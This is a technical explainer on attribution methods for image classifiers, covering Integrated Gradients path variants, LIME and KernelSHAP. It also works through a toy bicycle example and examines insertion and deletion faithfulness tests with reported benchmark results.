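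Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can differ, as the bicycle example shows. Let a, b and c be how far wheel A, wheel B and the frame have faded in, and suppose the output is 0.1 + 0.6ab + 0.2c. If we add up the pixel scores within each region, Integrated Gradients along the straight line gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the Shapley values. Now suppose the output is 0.1 + 0.6ab² + 0.2c instead. This agrees with the first formula whenever each region is fully present or fully absent, so v and the Shapley values are unchanged. But Integrated Gradients now gives 0.2 to wheel A and 0.4 to wheel B. The scores change only because the classifier responds differently to images with partly faded wheels, which no user will show it.

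Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight-line path by symmetry: if swapping two features never changes F, and the features have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they should get equal scores. They claim that no other single path guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four other sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely. I doubt this matters much to a user. The 2017 paper points out that the Shapley value, which averages over many paths, meets the same axioms. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives everything to x₁, the input that limits the output, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues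 call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

### Black pixels and faded photographs

With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph has x_i − x′_i = 0, so its score is zero whatever its gradient. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a photograph of black jets for which Integrated Gradients marks the jets as unimportant, apart from some artefacts just outside their outlines, even though the network is classifying the jets. A variant called Expected Gradients avoids the exact zero by averaging over baselines drawn from the dataset, since most photographs won't be black in the same place.

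The intermediate pictures cause a different problem. A photograph at half brightness looks underexposed, and a classifier may well have seen others like it, but at a twentieth of full brightness it looks like nothing a camera normally records. Because of saturation, much of the credit can come from this dark end of the path. In an example from *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021), the output hardly changes once the picture has reached 30% of its final brightness.

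The rest of the path also affects the scores. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the individual partial derivatives stayed large there, even though the output was no longer changing along the line. Positive and negative contributions cancel in the total, so completeness still holds, but they don't have to cancel at each pixel. This produces the speckle that Integrated Gradients maps often show on background unrelated to the predicted class.

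### Guided IG

Kapishnikov and colleagues respond by letting the classifier influence the path. Their method, Guided IG, starts at the baseline and computes the gradient at each step. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, it picks the 10% with the smallest absolute partial derivatives and moves only those towards the photograph. The aim is to move each pixel while the output is insensitive to it, so that its attribution accumulates little noise. The path still runs from baseline to image, so completeness still holds.

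For x₁x₂², this rule gives all of the attribution to x₂ in the limit of small steps. Just after the start, x₁ has the smaller partial derivative, so it moves first. Because x₂ is still almost zero, x₁ can move all the way to 1 with almost no change in the output.

The method behaves more strangely on the bicycle with the symmetric formula, 0.1 + 0.6ab + 0.2c. If we treat each region as one feature, the wheels start out tied. Suppose wheel A gets slightly ahead. Its partial derivative, 0.6b, is now smaller than wheel B's, 0.6a, so the rule keeps moving A until it is fully visible. The frame follows, and wheel B comes last. The scores are then close to 0 for wheel A, 0.6 for wheel B and 0.2 for the frame. If B had got ahead instead, A would have received the 0.6. A trivial difference between two interchangeable wheels can therefore decide which of them the map shows, and readers can't detect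 this from the map, even when it looks clean.

The Guided IG path can also move far from the straight line, into pictures where some pixels have their final colours and others are still black. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this by making the path pass through chosen points on the line, called anchors. More anchors keep the path closer to the line but bring back some of the straight path's noise. Guided IG has to take its steps one after another, because each depends on the previous gradient, whereas ordinary Integrated Gradients can evaluate all its pictures at once.

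### Blurred and generated intermediate pictures

Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it, which changes both the baseline and the intermediate pictures. A black jet against a bright sky is grey in the blurred copy, so its pixels change along the path and can get a score. The intermediate pictures look like out-of-focus photographs, which is probably better than the nearly black pictures on a path from a black baseline. But because the baseline is different, the scores add up to a different total, and a difference between this map and an ordinary one is not evidence that pixels interact.

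Manifold IG uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The path runs through the space of codes, and the decoder turns each point on it into a plausible image. According to Salek and Enguehard, the original version also requires retraining the classifier on the VAE's reconstructions, so it would explain the retrained classifier rather than the one in use.

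Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches as MA-GIG in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*. They argue that Guided IG inevitably leaves the manifold, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph vary together and the rule moves some without the others. MA-GIG instead applies the rule to the latent code, where changing one number alters many pixels together. At each step it decodes the current code, finds the latent numbers with the smallest gradients, moves those towards the photograph's code, and decodes again. Each pixel's score is the sum, over all steps, of its gradient times its change from one decoded picture to the next. The path begins at the true baseline and ends at the true photograph, so the scores are complete up to numerical error.

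Kim and colleagues tested nine combinations of three datasets and three convolutional networks. Their main measure, DiffID, is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. On ImageNet they found:

| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Inception-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.202 |
| Manifold IG | 0.152 | 0.217 | 0.160 |
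| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.284 | 0.277 |
| MA-GIG | 0.271 | 0.326 | 0.328 |

MA-GIG came first in eight of the nine combinations. Manifold IG scored below plain Integrated Gradients in eight of the nine, so plausible intermediate pictures did not help by themselves. A more accurate VAE did not guarantee a better score either. Of four VAEs tried with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the one with the lowest reconstruction error produced the lowest DiffID score.

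This may mean that paths through plausible pictures give worse explanations, or that insertion and deletion are the wrong test for them. Those tests query the classifier on photographs with pixels missing, and there is no reason to expect a method built to avoid such pictures to predict how the classifier will respond to them. Kim and colleagues argue that taking the difference of the two curves cancels the distortion they share. That would help only to the extent that the distortion is the same in both, and a nearly empty picture with a few pixels inserted has little in common with a photograph that has lost a few. The paper also reports that MA-GIG's intermediate pictures were closer to the photograph than Guided IG's on a measure of perceptual similarity. This confirms that the path works as intended, but it does not show whether the scores are better.

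### Geodesic IG

Salek and Enguehard want a path that avoids steep regions of the classifier, and they define it as a shortest path, or geodesic. The length of a path is the total amount by which the output changes along it, counting rises and falls alike:

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t))\right| dt$$

This definition doesn't determine a unique path. No path can be shorter than |F(x) − F(x′)|, and every path on which the output never reverses direction has exactly that length. For x₁x₂², the straight line and the curve x₂ = x₁² both have this minimum length, but the line gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3 while the curve gives 1/5 and 4/5. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique where the classifier is flat, but this example shows that they can also be non-unique elsewhere. For images, they start with the straight line and bend it away from high gradients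 while keeping it fairly close to its original position. They state that this is a heuristic and doesn't minimise the length.

They also propose a new axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires the absolute values of the scores to add up to the absolute change in output. Their theorem is that a path satisfies this axiom if and only if the path is a geodesic. This can't be right as stated. Take f = x₁ − x₂ from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The function has no interactions, so every path, geodesic or not, gives scores of 2 and −1. The output rises by 1, but the absolute scores add up to 3. We also wouldn't want to get rid of the −1, since x₂ does lower the output.

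The method can give a black pixel a non-zero score, because a bent path may brighten the pixel and darken it again while other pixels change. This requires the general path formula, which keeps the pixel's movement inside the integral. The paper also prints a version with the factor x_i − x′_i outside the integral, which gives a black pixel a score of zero on every path.

Salek and Enguehard evaluated Geodesic IG on 100 photographs from Pascal VOC, a dataset of labelled everyday scenes. They masked from 1% to 65% of each image, starting with the highest-ranked pixels, and measured how far the class probability fell. This is a deletion test, though they call it something else. Geodesic IG scored 0.27, Integrated Gradients 0.21, Guided IG 0.20 and a random ranking 0.16. They give no confidence intervals. The path search took about 14 minutes per image, compared with about one second for Integrated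 Gradients.

### FRInGe

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) removes the need to choose a baseline image. The method starts from the photograph and alters it step by step until, ideally, the classifier assigns every class the same probability. The Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, determines the sequence of predictions to pass through. At each step, the algorithm looks for a small, spatially smooth change to the image that brings the prediction closer to the next one in the sequence. The attribution is the integral of the logit's gradient along the resulting path between the photograph and the final image.

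A classifier can become undecided about a picture that still contains evidence of the object. Martino and Tschiatschek show this with a version of their method that has no smoothing and uses a simpler search. On one photograph, the prediction became much less certain while the picture still looked like the original. Changes too subtle for a person to notice can confuse a classifier without removing the object, so the path's endpoint depends heavily on the smoothing.

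The numerical sum can also be inaccurate. The scores' total differed from the change in output by about 1% on ResNet-18 but by 42% on ResNet-50, even though Martino and Tschiatschek measured the change to the endpoint the algorithm actually reached. Each explanation took 44 to 319 seconds, depending on the network, compared with 2 to 15 seconds for Integrated Gradients with 300 steps.

They compared FRInGe with ten other methods on 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six networks. FRInGe did best on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, a variant of insertion and deletion that also penalises a map when the share of the total score inserted so far differs from the share of the output recovered. On its insertion version, FRInGe beat all ten methods on five of the six networks. On ordinary insertion and deletion, Blur IG was the best of the other methods and often beat FRInGe. For ResNet-18, the areas under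 the insertion curve were 0.563 for Blur IG, 0.492 for FRInGe and 0.415 for Integrated Gradients.

Martino and Tschiatschek suspect that Blur IG benefits from the test, which fills missing pixels with blur. I think their suspicion is reasonable, but it also applies to their own method, because they tuned its settings on a subset of the test photographs. For the tuning they used insertion, deletion and a measure of how well the scores predict the effect of small random noise. They did not use Magnitude Aligned Scoring, but it is built from the same kind of curves as insertion and deletion.

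Other recent variants modify the method without searching for a better sequence of pictures. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) changes how much weight each gradient gets. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces each picture on the path with a distribution of pictures and follows the average output as the distribution reveals more of the photograph.

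### Gradients that follow the data

Keeping the path on the manifold ensures only that we take the gradients at points on the manifold. A partial derivative still describes what happens when one pixel changes alone, and that change may lead off the manifold. In the earlier example, two pixels are always equal in the data. If they can now take any shade of grey, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on the manifold. The classifiers f = x₁ and h = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) have the same output on every real image, but integrating along this line gives the two pixels scores of 1 and 0 for f and of 11 and −10 for h. Neither function has interactions, so any other path between the same endpoints would give the same scores.

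Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, look at the direction of the map itself. At any natural image, some small changes produce another natural image, such as a slightly thicker stroke in a handwritten digit. These directions make up the tangent space of the manifold. Treat the attribution map as one long vector E, project it onto the tangent space, and compare lengths:

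$$\text{fraction in tangent space} = \frac{\lVert \text{proj}_{T}\,E\rVert}{\lVert E\rVert}$$

The fraction is 1 if the map lies entirely along natural changes and 0 if it is perpendicular to them. The hypothesis is that maps with a higher fraction are more "structured and explanatory".

To test it, Bordt and colleagues needed to know the manifold. They trained a VAE with ten latent variables on handwritten digits of 32 by 32 pixels, then used it to generate a new dataset in which every image lay on a known ten-dimensional surface in 1,024-dimensional space. They then trained a classifier on the generated digits. The fraction for a random vector would be about √(10/1024), or 0.1. It was 0.31 for the classifier's gradient and 0.40 for the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. They also used larger digits, handwritten letters, small colour photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans, estimating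 the manifold with an autoencoder where they could not generate good images. Integrated Gradients was more aligned than the raw gradient on all six datasets.

People preferred the aligned maps. In 600 comparisons of two maps for the same digit, participants picked the more aligned map as more structured 315 times and the other map 143 times. In 300 comparisons on colour photographs, they judged the gradient multiplied by the pixel values better than the raw gradient at highlighting the object 217 times, and worse 36 times.

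These are judgments of plausibility, though. The participants did not know that the pictures were explanations, so they could hardly have judged whether the explanations were true. Bordt and colleagues don't claim that alignment is enough. They note that a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured but has nothing to do with the classifier. One of their results shows this even better. On the small digits, they ranked pixels using only the tangent space and no classifier, and this ranking beat every attribution method on a benchmark that removes the top-ranked pixels and retrains.

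They do hold that alignment is necessary, and that a map without a meaningful relation to the data is no explanation even if it shows something highly salient to the model. I would not call alignment necessary for faithfulness. With the two equal pixels, the tangent space is the direction in which both change together. The gradient of f = x₁ is (1, 0), and its fraction in tangent space is 0.71. Projecting it onto that space gives (0.5, 0.5), which is perfectly aligned. But like the conditional scores, the projected gradient gives credit to a pixel that f does not depend on.

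The measure is still useful as a warning. The gradient of h, (11, −10), has a fraction of only 0.05, so nearly all of it describes changes that never occur in the data, and the 11 is a poor guide to a pixel's importance in ordinary images. The classifier's accuracy would not have revealed this. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients perpendicular to the manifold on almost half of the data, and in their digit experiment alignment rose early in training and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, raised the gradient's fraction on the small digits from 0.31 to 0.68. But it produced a different classifier, so the better-looking maps explain that classifier and not the original.

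## Computing scores by fitting a local surrogate model

Integrated Gradients requires the classifier's gradients, which are unavailable to someone who can only submit images and read the outputs. A local surrogate can still be used, because its scores come from a linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs on masked copies of the photograph.

### LIME on one photograph

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The standard software for images differs from the original in some details. With the default settings that Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) set out in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, it works like this:

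1. An algorithm called quickshift cuts the photograph into superpixels by grouping nearby pixels of similar colour. In Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments this gave about 60 superpixels on average.
2. LIME draws 1,000 random masks. For each mask it tosses a fair coin for every superpixel to decide whether to keep it (z = 1) or remove it (z = 0).
3. It fills each removed superpixel with that superpixel's own mean colour.
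4. It queries the classifier on all 1,000 pictures.
5. It gives each picture a weight, which is smaller the more superpixels are missing.
6. It fits a linear model to the outputs and highlights the superpixels with the highest positive scores, usually five.

If t is the fraction of superpixels removed, the weight in step 5 is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-t}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

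The kernel width ν is 0.25 by default. At this width, the untouched photograph has a weight of 1, and a copy with half of its superpixels missing has a weight of 0.50.

The linear model in step 6 is the additive stand-in g(z) = φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ. Writing S_k for the superpixels kept in sample k, LIME chooses the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi_k\bigl(v(S_k)-g(z_k)\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i\phi_i^2$$

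The second term, a ridge penalty, shrinks the scores towards zero. With λ = 1 and 1,000 samples of ordinary weight, it has little effect.

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted the surrogate model to be sparse, because people can't take in hundreds of scores. They first used the Lasso to select K superpixels and then fitted scores to those alone. With K = 10, they explained why Google's Inception network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and the explanation highlighted the fretboard. By default, the software fits a score to every superpixel and limits only how many are displayed.

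### The bicycle as a regression

The bicycle has only eight masks, so we can use all of them instead of sampling. If we weight them equally and drop the penalty, a region's score is the mean output over the masks that keep it minus the mean over the masks that remove it. For wheel A that is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Wheel B also gets 0.3, the frame gets 0.2, and the intercept φ₀ is −0.05.

| Regions kept | Output v | Fitted value g | Residual v − g |
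|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| A, B | 0.7 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| A, C | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| B, C | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.75 | +0.15 |

The residuals show the interaction that is missing from the scores. They are positive when both wheels are present or both are absent, and negative when only one is present. The classifier in which each wheel adds 0.3 by itself has the same map, but its residuals would all be zero, so anyone who keeps the residuals can tell the two classifiers apart.

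R², a common summary of the residuals, is the share of the variation in the output that the fit accounts for. The squared residuals add up to 0.18, and the squared deviations of v from its mean add up to 0.62, so R² = 1 − 0.18/0.62, or about 0.71. The remaining 0.29 isn't sampling error, because we used every mask.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this regression return Shapley values, and called the resulting method KernelSHAP. It has no penalty, and a mask that keeps s of the d regions gets the weight

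$$\pi(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

The empty and full masks have infinite weight, so the fit must match the output exactly on the baseline and on the photograph. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) write this as two constraints, that φ₀ equals v with no region kept and that the scores are complete. Computing the Shapley value by least squares long predates SHAP, and Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, trace it to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues.

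We can see why it works by checking Shapley's four conditions. The constraints guarantee that the scores sum to the whole gain. The least-squares scores for a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of the separate scores. Interchangeable regions get equal scores because the weight depends only on s, the number of regions a mask keeps. With the same constraints, these three conditions would hold for any other weights that depend only on s. The fourth condition, that a region which never changes v gets a score of zero, depends on the particular formula.

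With three regions, the formula gives the six masks between empty and full equal weights of 1/3, and the fit returns 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose we trusted the less damaged pictures more and gave those with one region missing three times the weight of those with one region left. With the same constraints, the best fit would be 0.35 for each wheel and 0.1 for the frame. The frame adds 0.2 to every picture, but its score would halve because the regression can reduce its errors on the wheels by shifting credit from the frame to them.

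The constraints also make the fit worse. KernelSHAP's scores for the bicycle are the same as in the equal-weight fit, but its intercept is 0.1 instead of −0.05. This brings back the errors of 0.3 on the four masks with exactly one wheel, so R² over the eight masks drops from 0.71 to 0.42.

The two sets of scores agree here because the bicycle's only interaction is between two regions. They differ for a classifier that outputs 1 when all three regions are visible and 0 otherwise. Each region's Shapley value is then 1/3. The equal-weight fit gives each region 1/4, because the mean output is 1/4 over the masks that keep the region and 0 over the masks that remove it. These scores add up to only 0.75, and the fit's R² is 0.43.

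Garreau and Mardaoui prove a general version for a detector that responds only if all of p superpixels are visible. With many samples and a wide kernel, LIME gives each of these superpixels a score of about 1/2^(p−1), and runs of LIME on a handwritten digit matched this prediction. With p = 5, the five scores add up to about 0.31, whereas Shapley values would add up to 1.

### Segmentation and filling

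This result makes LIME sensitive to where the superpixel borders are. Suppose the segmentation cuts wheel A in two, and the classifier adds its 0.6 only when both halves and wheel B are present. In the equal-weight fit, each of the three pieces gets 0.6/4 = 0.15. The frame still gets 0.2, so it now ranks first, although each wheel outranked it before the cut. Under the Shapley value, the pieces would get 0.2 each and tie with the frame. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the score halves even if only a sliver of the shape falls into a second superpixel.

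Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, show how much the choice of segmentation can affect LIME's rankings. They applied LIME to a ResNet-50 trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents in 16 categories. Many of the documents carry identification codes that differ by category, and earlier work had found that classifiers exploit them. With text boxes from character-recognition software as the regions, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, another superpixel algorithm, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39.

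Telnoff and colleagues blame superpixels that merge the code with the paper around it, but splitting the code between superpixels is at least as plausible a cause. When a merged superpixel contains the whole code, LIME still removes all of the code at once. If the classifier needs several digits together, though, each extra split between them halves the score of each piece.

According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), noise in the image also changes the sizes of the superpixels, and therefore the areas that LIME marks as relevant. *LIMEcraft* proposes letting the user draw the regions by hand.

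For the filling, the clearest case is a linear classifier with coefficient c_u for pixel u. Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME's score for superpixel j then approaches

$$\phi_j=\sum_{u\in j}c_u\,(x_u-\bar{x}_u)$$

where x̄_u is the value that the filling gives to pixel u. The kernel width drops out. As with the black tyre painted black, a superpixel that looks like its filling gets a score near zero. The default settings make this likely, because quickshift looks for patches of even colour and LIME then fills them with their mean colour. The plain red part of a stop sign, for instance, would hardly change. A fixed colour causes this problem only for superpixels of that colour, but on a convolutional network the choice of colour can rearrange the whole ranking, as Jain and colleagues found.

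The formula also connects LIME with Integrated Gradients. If we replace the classifier with a linear function whose coefficients are the classifier's average gradients between the filled image and the photograph, the formula gives the Integrated Gradients scores summed over each superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui compared the two methods' top five superpixels using the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for InceptionV3, where random choice would give about 0.05.

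### How local is local?

LIME's kernel measures nearness by the number of removed superpixels. If we fit all eight masks of the bicycle photograph with the default kernel instead of equal weights, each wheel gets 0.46 and the frame 0.20. A narrower kernel would bring each wheel closer to 0.6, its score when we erase it alone, and a wider one would bring it closer to 0.3.

With more superpixels, the default kernel has almost no effect on the scores, because flipping a fair coin for each superpixel rarely produces a picture close to the original. With 60 superpixels, the chance that even one of 1,000 random masks removes six or fewer is about one in 20 million. About 95% of the masks keep between 23 and 37 superpixels, and the weights over this range only vary from 0.31 to 0.69. If the two wheels were 2 of the 60 superpixels, each would get a score of about 0.31, nearly the same as with equal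 weights.

So a typical LIME sample is a photograph with half of its superpixels removed. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found that the distance between LIME's samples and the original on ImageNet was about 0.7 times the length of the image vector, as we would expect from blacking out half of a picture. Jain and colleagues' ResNet was already making mostly unrelated predictions with a quarter of the image black. The original version of LIME was more local because Ribeiro and colleagues also drew the number of kept superpixels at random, so a fair share of their samples had only a few missing.

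KernelSHAP isn't local. Its weights are symmetric, so a picture with only one superpixel left counts as much as a picture with only one missing. When it samples masks for 60 superpixels in proportion to their weights, about 27% of the pictures are nearly intact, missing six superpixels or fewer, and another 27% are nearly blank, keeping six or fewer. LIME queries far fewer nearly intact pictures than KernelSHAP does.

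Narrowing LIME's kernel doesn't help much, because the sample doesn't include pictures close to the original. At a width of 0.05, a picture with 40% of its superpixels removed has about 20 million times the weight of one with 60% removed. Only a handful of samples then influence the fit, and even their weights are so small that the ridge penalty dominates and pushes the scores towards zero.

### Repeating the fit

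Because the masks are random, two runs of LIME on the same photograph give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made their method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Green LIME* (2025) describes instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME.

Measurements of this instability vary a lot. On 100 ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten random seeds and found a Jaccard index of about 0.4 between the top 20 superpixels, even with more than 2,000 samples. At that index, two lists of 20 share about 11 superpixels. In contrast, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a concordance of 0.889 over ten runs on each of 100 images, where 1 means identical rankings. That figure covers only the ten superpixels with the largest average scores, whose order should be the easiest to reproduce. Tan and colleagues also analysed a steeper kernel than the one above.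 Their kernel gives a picture with 10 of 20 superpixels missing a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so the penalty dominates the fit.

One of their remedies builds the weights into the sampling, so that every sample counts equally. They report stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples. But at the kernel width they call the default, their formula removes each superpixel with a probability of about one in nine million. If the experiment followed the formula, the runs agreed because nearly all of the samples were the untouched photograph. Another of their remedies adds random noise to the pixels instead of removing superpixels. The noisy images stay closer to the photograph, but they can also be off the manifold, and the scores no longer measure the effect of removing a region.

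Covert and Lee found that KernelSHAP's error came almost entirely from variance, with negligible bias. The variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. They estimate the remaining uncertainty during the run, so the program can stop once the scores are precise enough. They also recommend pairing each mask with its opposite, which keeps exactly the regions the first removes, to make the estimates converge faster.

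The number of regions matters as well. Telnoff and colleagues compared repeated runs of LIME by rank correlation and also recorded R²:

| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Text boxes and a 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Agreement between runs rose with the number of samples and fell with the number of regions. Runs that agree don't necessarily fit well, since SLIC gave much more repeatable scores than quickshift but a lower R².

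R² can be misleading if we compute it on the same masks we used for the fit. Even if the outputs are pure noise, a regression with 60 scores gets an average R² of about 0.6 with 100 samples and about 0.06 with 1,000. This overfitting might explain why R² rose slightly between the last two rows of the table while agreement fell.

A better check is to fit the scores, draw a few hundred new masks in the same way, query the classifier on them, and compute R² from the fitted scores' errors on these masks. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how faithful the fit is, but computing it on the original samples. Any report of R² needs to include the segmentation, the filling, the kernel width and the number of samples, since R² would change with any of them.

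If repeated runs disagree, the problem can be fixed by taking more samples or using fewer regions. If they agree and R² on fresh masks is still low, more samples won't help. With a fixed filling, the same mask always produces the same output, so the remaining error must come from interactions, as in the bicycle's 0.71. A high R² shows only that the effects add up over the masked pictures. If a classifier's "bicycle" output fell by the same amount for every grey patch, whatever the patch covered, R² would be 1, but the scores would describe only the classifier's response to grey patches.

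## Running an insertion or deletion test

Insertion and deletion tests need only a ranking of the pixels, so researchers can run them on any attribution map, including the many whose scores aren't meant to predict the size of the output and so can't be checked with R² on fresh masks. A deletion test removes pixels from the highest score down and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts from the baseline, adds pixels in the same order, and records how fast the output rises. If the classifier depends on the highest-ranked pixels, most of the change should come early. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, describe these tests as the usual deciding measure for new attribution methods.

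### The procedure

1. Rank the pixels by score, with a fixed rule for ties. Ties are common, because LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score.
2. Choose a step size. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, moving one pixel at a time takes 50,176 queries, and moving 224 at a time takes 224.
3. Choose the baseline that supplies the missing pixels.
4. Choose the output to record. A probability near 1 can stay almost flat while the logit is already falling, so the two can favour different maps.
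5. Delete or insert the pixels step by step. Record the output before the first step as h₀ and the output after step k as h_k.
6. Compute the area under the curve (AUC).
7. Run the same test on random rankings and compare.

With K equal steps, the trapezoid rule gives

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{h_0}{2} + h_1 + \dots + h_{K-1} + \frac{h_K}{2}\right)$$

A good map has a low AUC for deletion and a high one for insertion. These scores mean little without the test's settings. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies run the test over the whole image, while others stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. The baseline can also change which method ranks first, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found when it ranked more than 15 methods by deletion.

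The random rankings should use the same units as the test. Wang and Wang deleted random patches of different sizes and found that, for the same share of the image removed, the output fell faster with smaller patches. A random ranking of single pixels can therefore score well on deletion without any information about the classifier, and a smooth map that removes one solid area at a time might score worse. Shuffling patches of a fixed size and grouping the map's scores into the same patches makes the comparison fairer.

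### From pixel flipping to RISE

The tests grew out of pixel flipping, in which Bach and colleagues inverted the pixels of binary images one at a time. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended this to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels, replaced them in order with random colours, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture. They used random colours so that a region would count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the output. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

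Their score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop in output from its starting value:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(h_0 - h_k\bigr)$$

Here L is the number of squares replaced, and a higher score is better. Samek and colleagues averaged the score over 5,040 images from each of three datasets, and layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three. They also included random rankings, and on SUN397, a collection of scenes, maps made from the size of the gradient did worse than random. Without the random rankings, the test would only have shown that the gradient maps came last. The classifier was trained on another collection, MIT Places, and on images from that collection the gradient maps beat random rankings, at least in the early steps. Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients are unreliable on SUN397 because its images differ from those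 used to train the classifier.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed insertion and deletion in the form most studies now follow. Its deletion test sets pixels to zero, which is black for raw pixel values but the dataset's mean colour for the normalised values many classifiers expect. Its insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels.

Insertion starts from a blurred canvas because, on a plain one, the outline of the revealed area can act as evidence. An oval patch, for example, may look like a balloon. Blurring removes the sharp edges that would produce such outlines. Deletion uses a plain filling because blur is less useful there, as it leaves some of the evidence in place.

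RISE is also the name of their attribution method, which scores a pixel by the classifier's average output over thousands of random masks that keep it. They compared it with three other methods on ImageNet:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
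| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

The sliding window covers one square at a time, and Grad-CAM weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients. RISE scored best in all four comparisons. But the table doesn't include a random ranking as a baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 0.1076 is due to the map.

Insertion AUCs are better for ResNet-50, but every method has a lower, and so better, deletion AUC on VGG-16. Petsiuk and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the values are better for ResNet-50, which they expected because it is the better classifier. One likely reason for the lower deletion AUCs is that a less confident classifier starts its deletion curve lower, which reduces the area whatever the map. Samek and colleagues also found that AOPC rose with a network's accuracy during training. An AUC therefore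 depends on the classifier as well as the map, so values from different classifiers aren't comparable.

### Two tests, two winners

The bicycle's output is 0.1, plus 0.6 if both wheels (A and B) are visible, plus 0.2 if the frame (C) is visible. Since the wheels are interchangeable, three orders cover all the cases:

| Order | Outputs, insertion | Insertion AUC | Outputs, deletion | Deletion AUC |
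|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.433 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.367 |
| A, C, B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.300 |
| C, A, B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.367 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.433 |
| Average of all orders | | 0.367 | | 0.367 |

For the order A, B, C, the insertion AUC is (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.45)/3 = 0.433. This is the best insertion result, and the Shapley values give the same order. On deletion, however, the Shapley ranking does no better than a random order does on average. The best deletion order is A, C, B, which is the worst insertion order.

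The best order differs between the two tests because the wheels interact. Deleting either wheel loses the whole 0.6, so the frame should be deleted next. Insertion gains the 0.6 only once both wheels are present, so the second wheel should be inserted right after the first.

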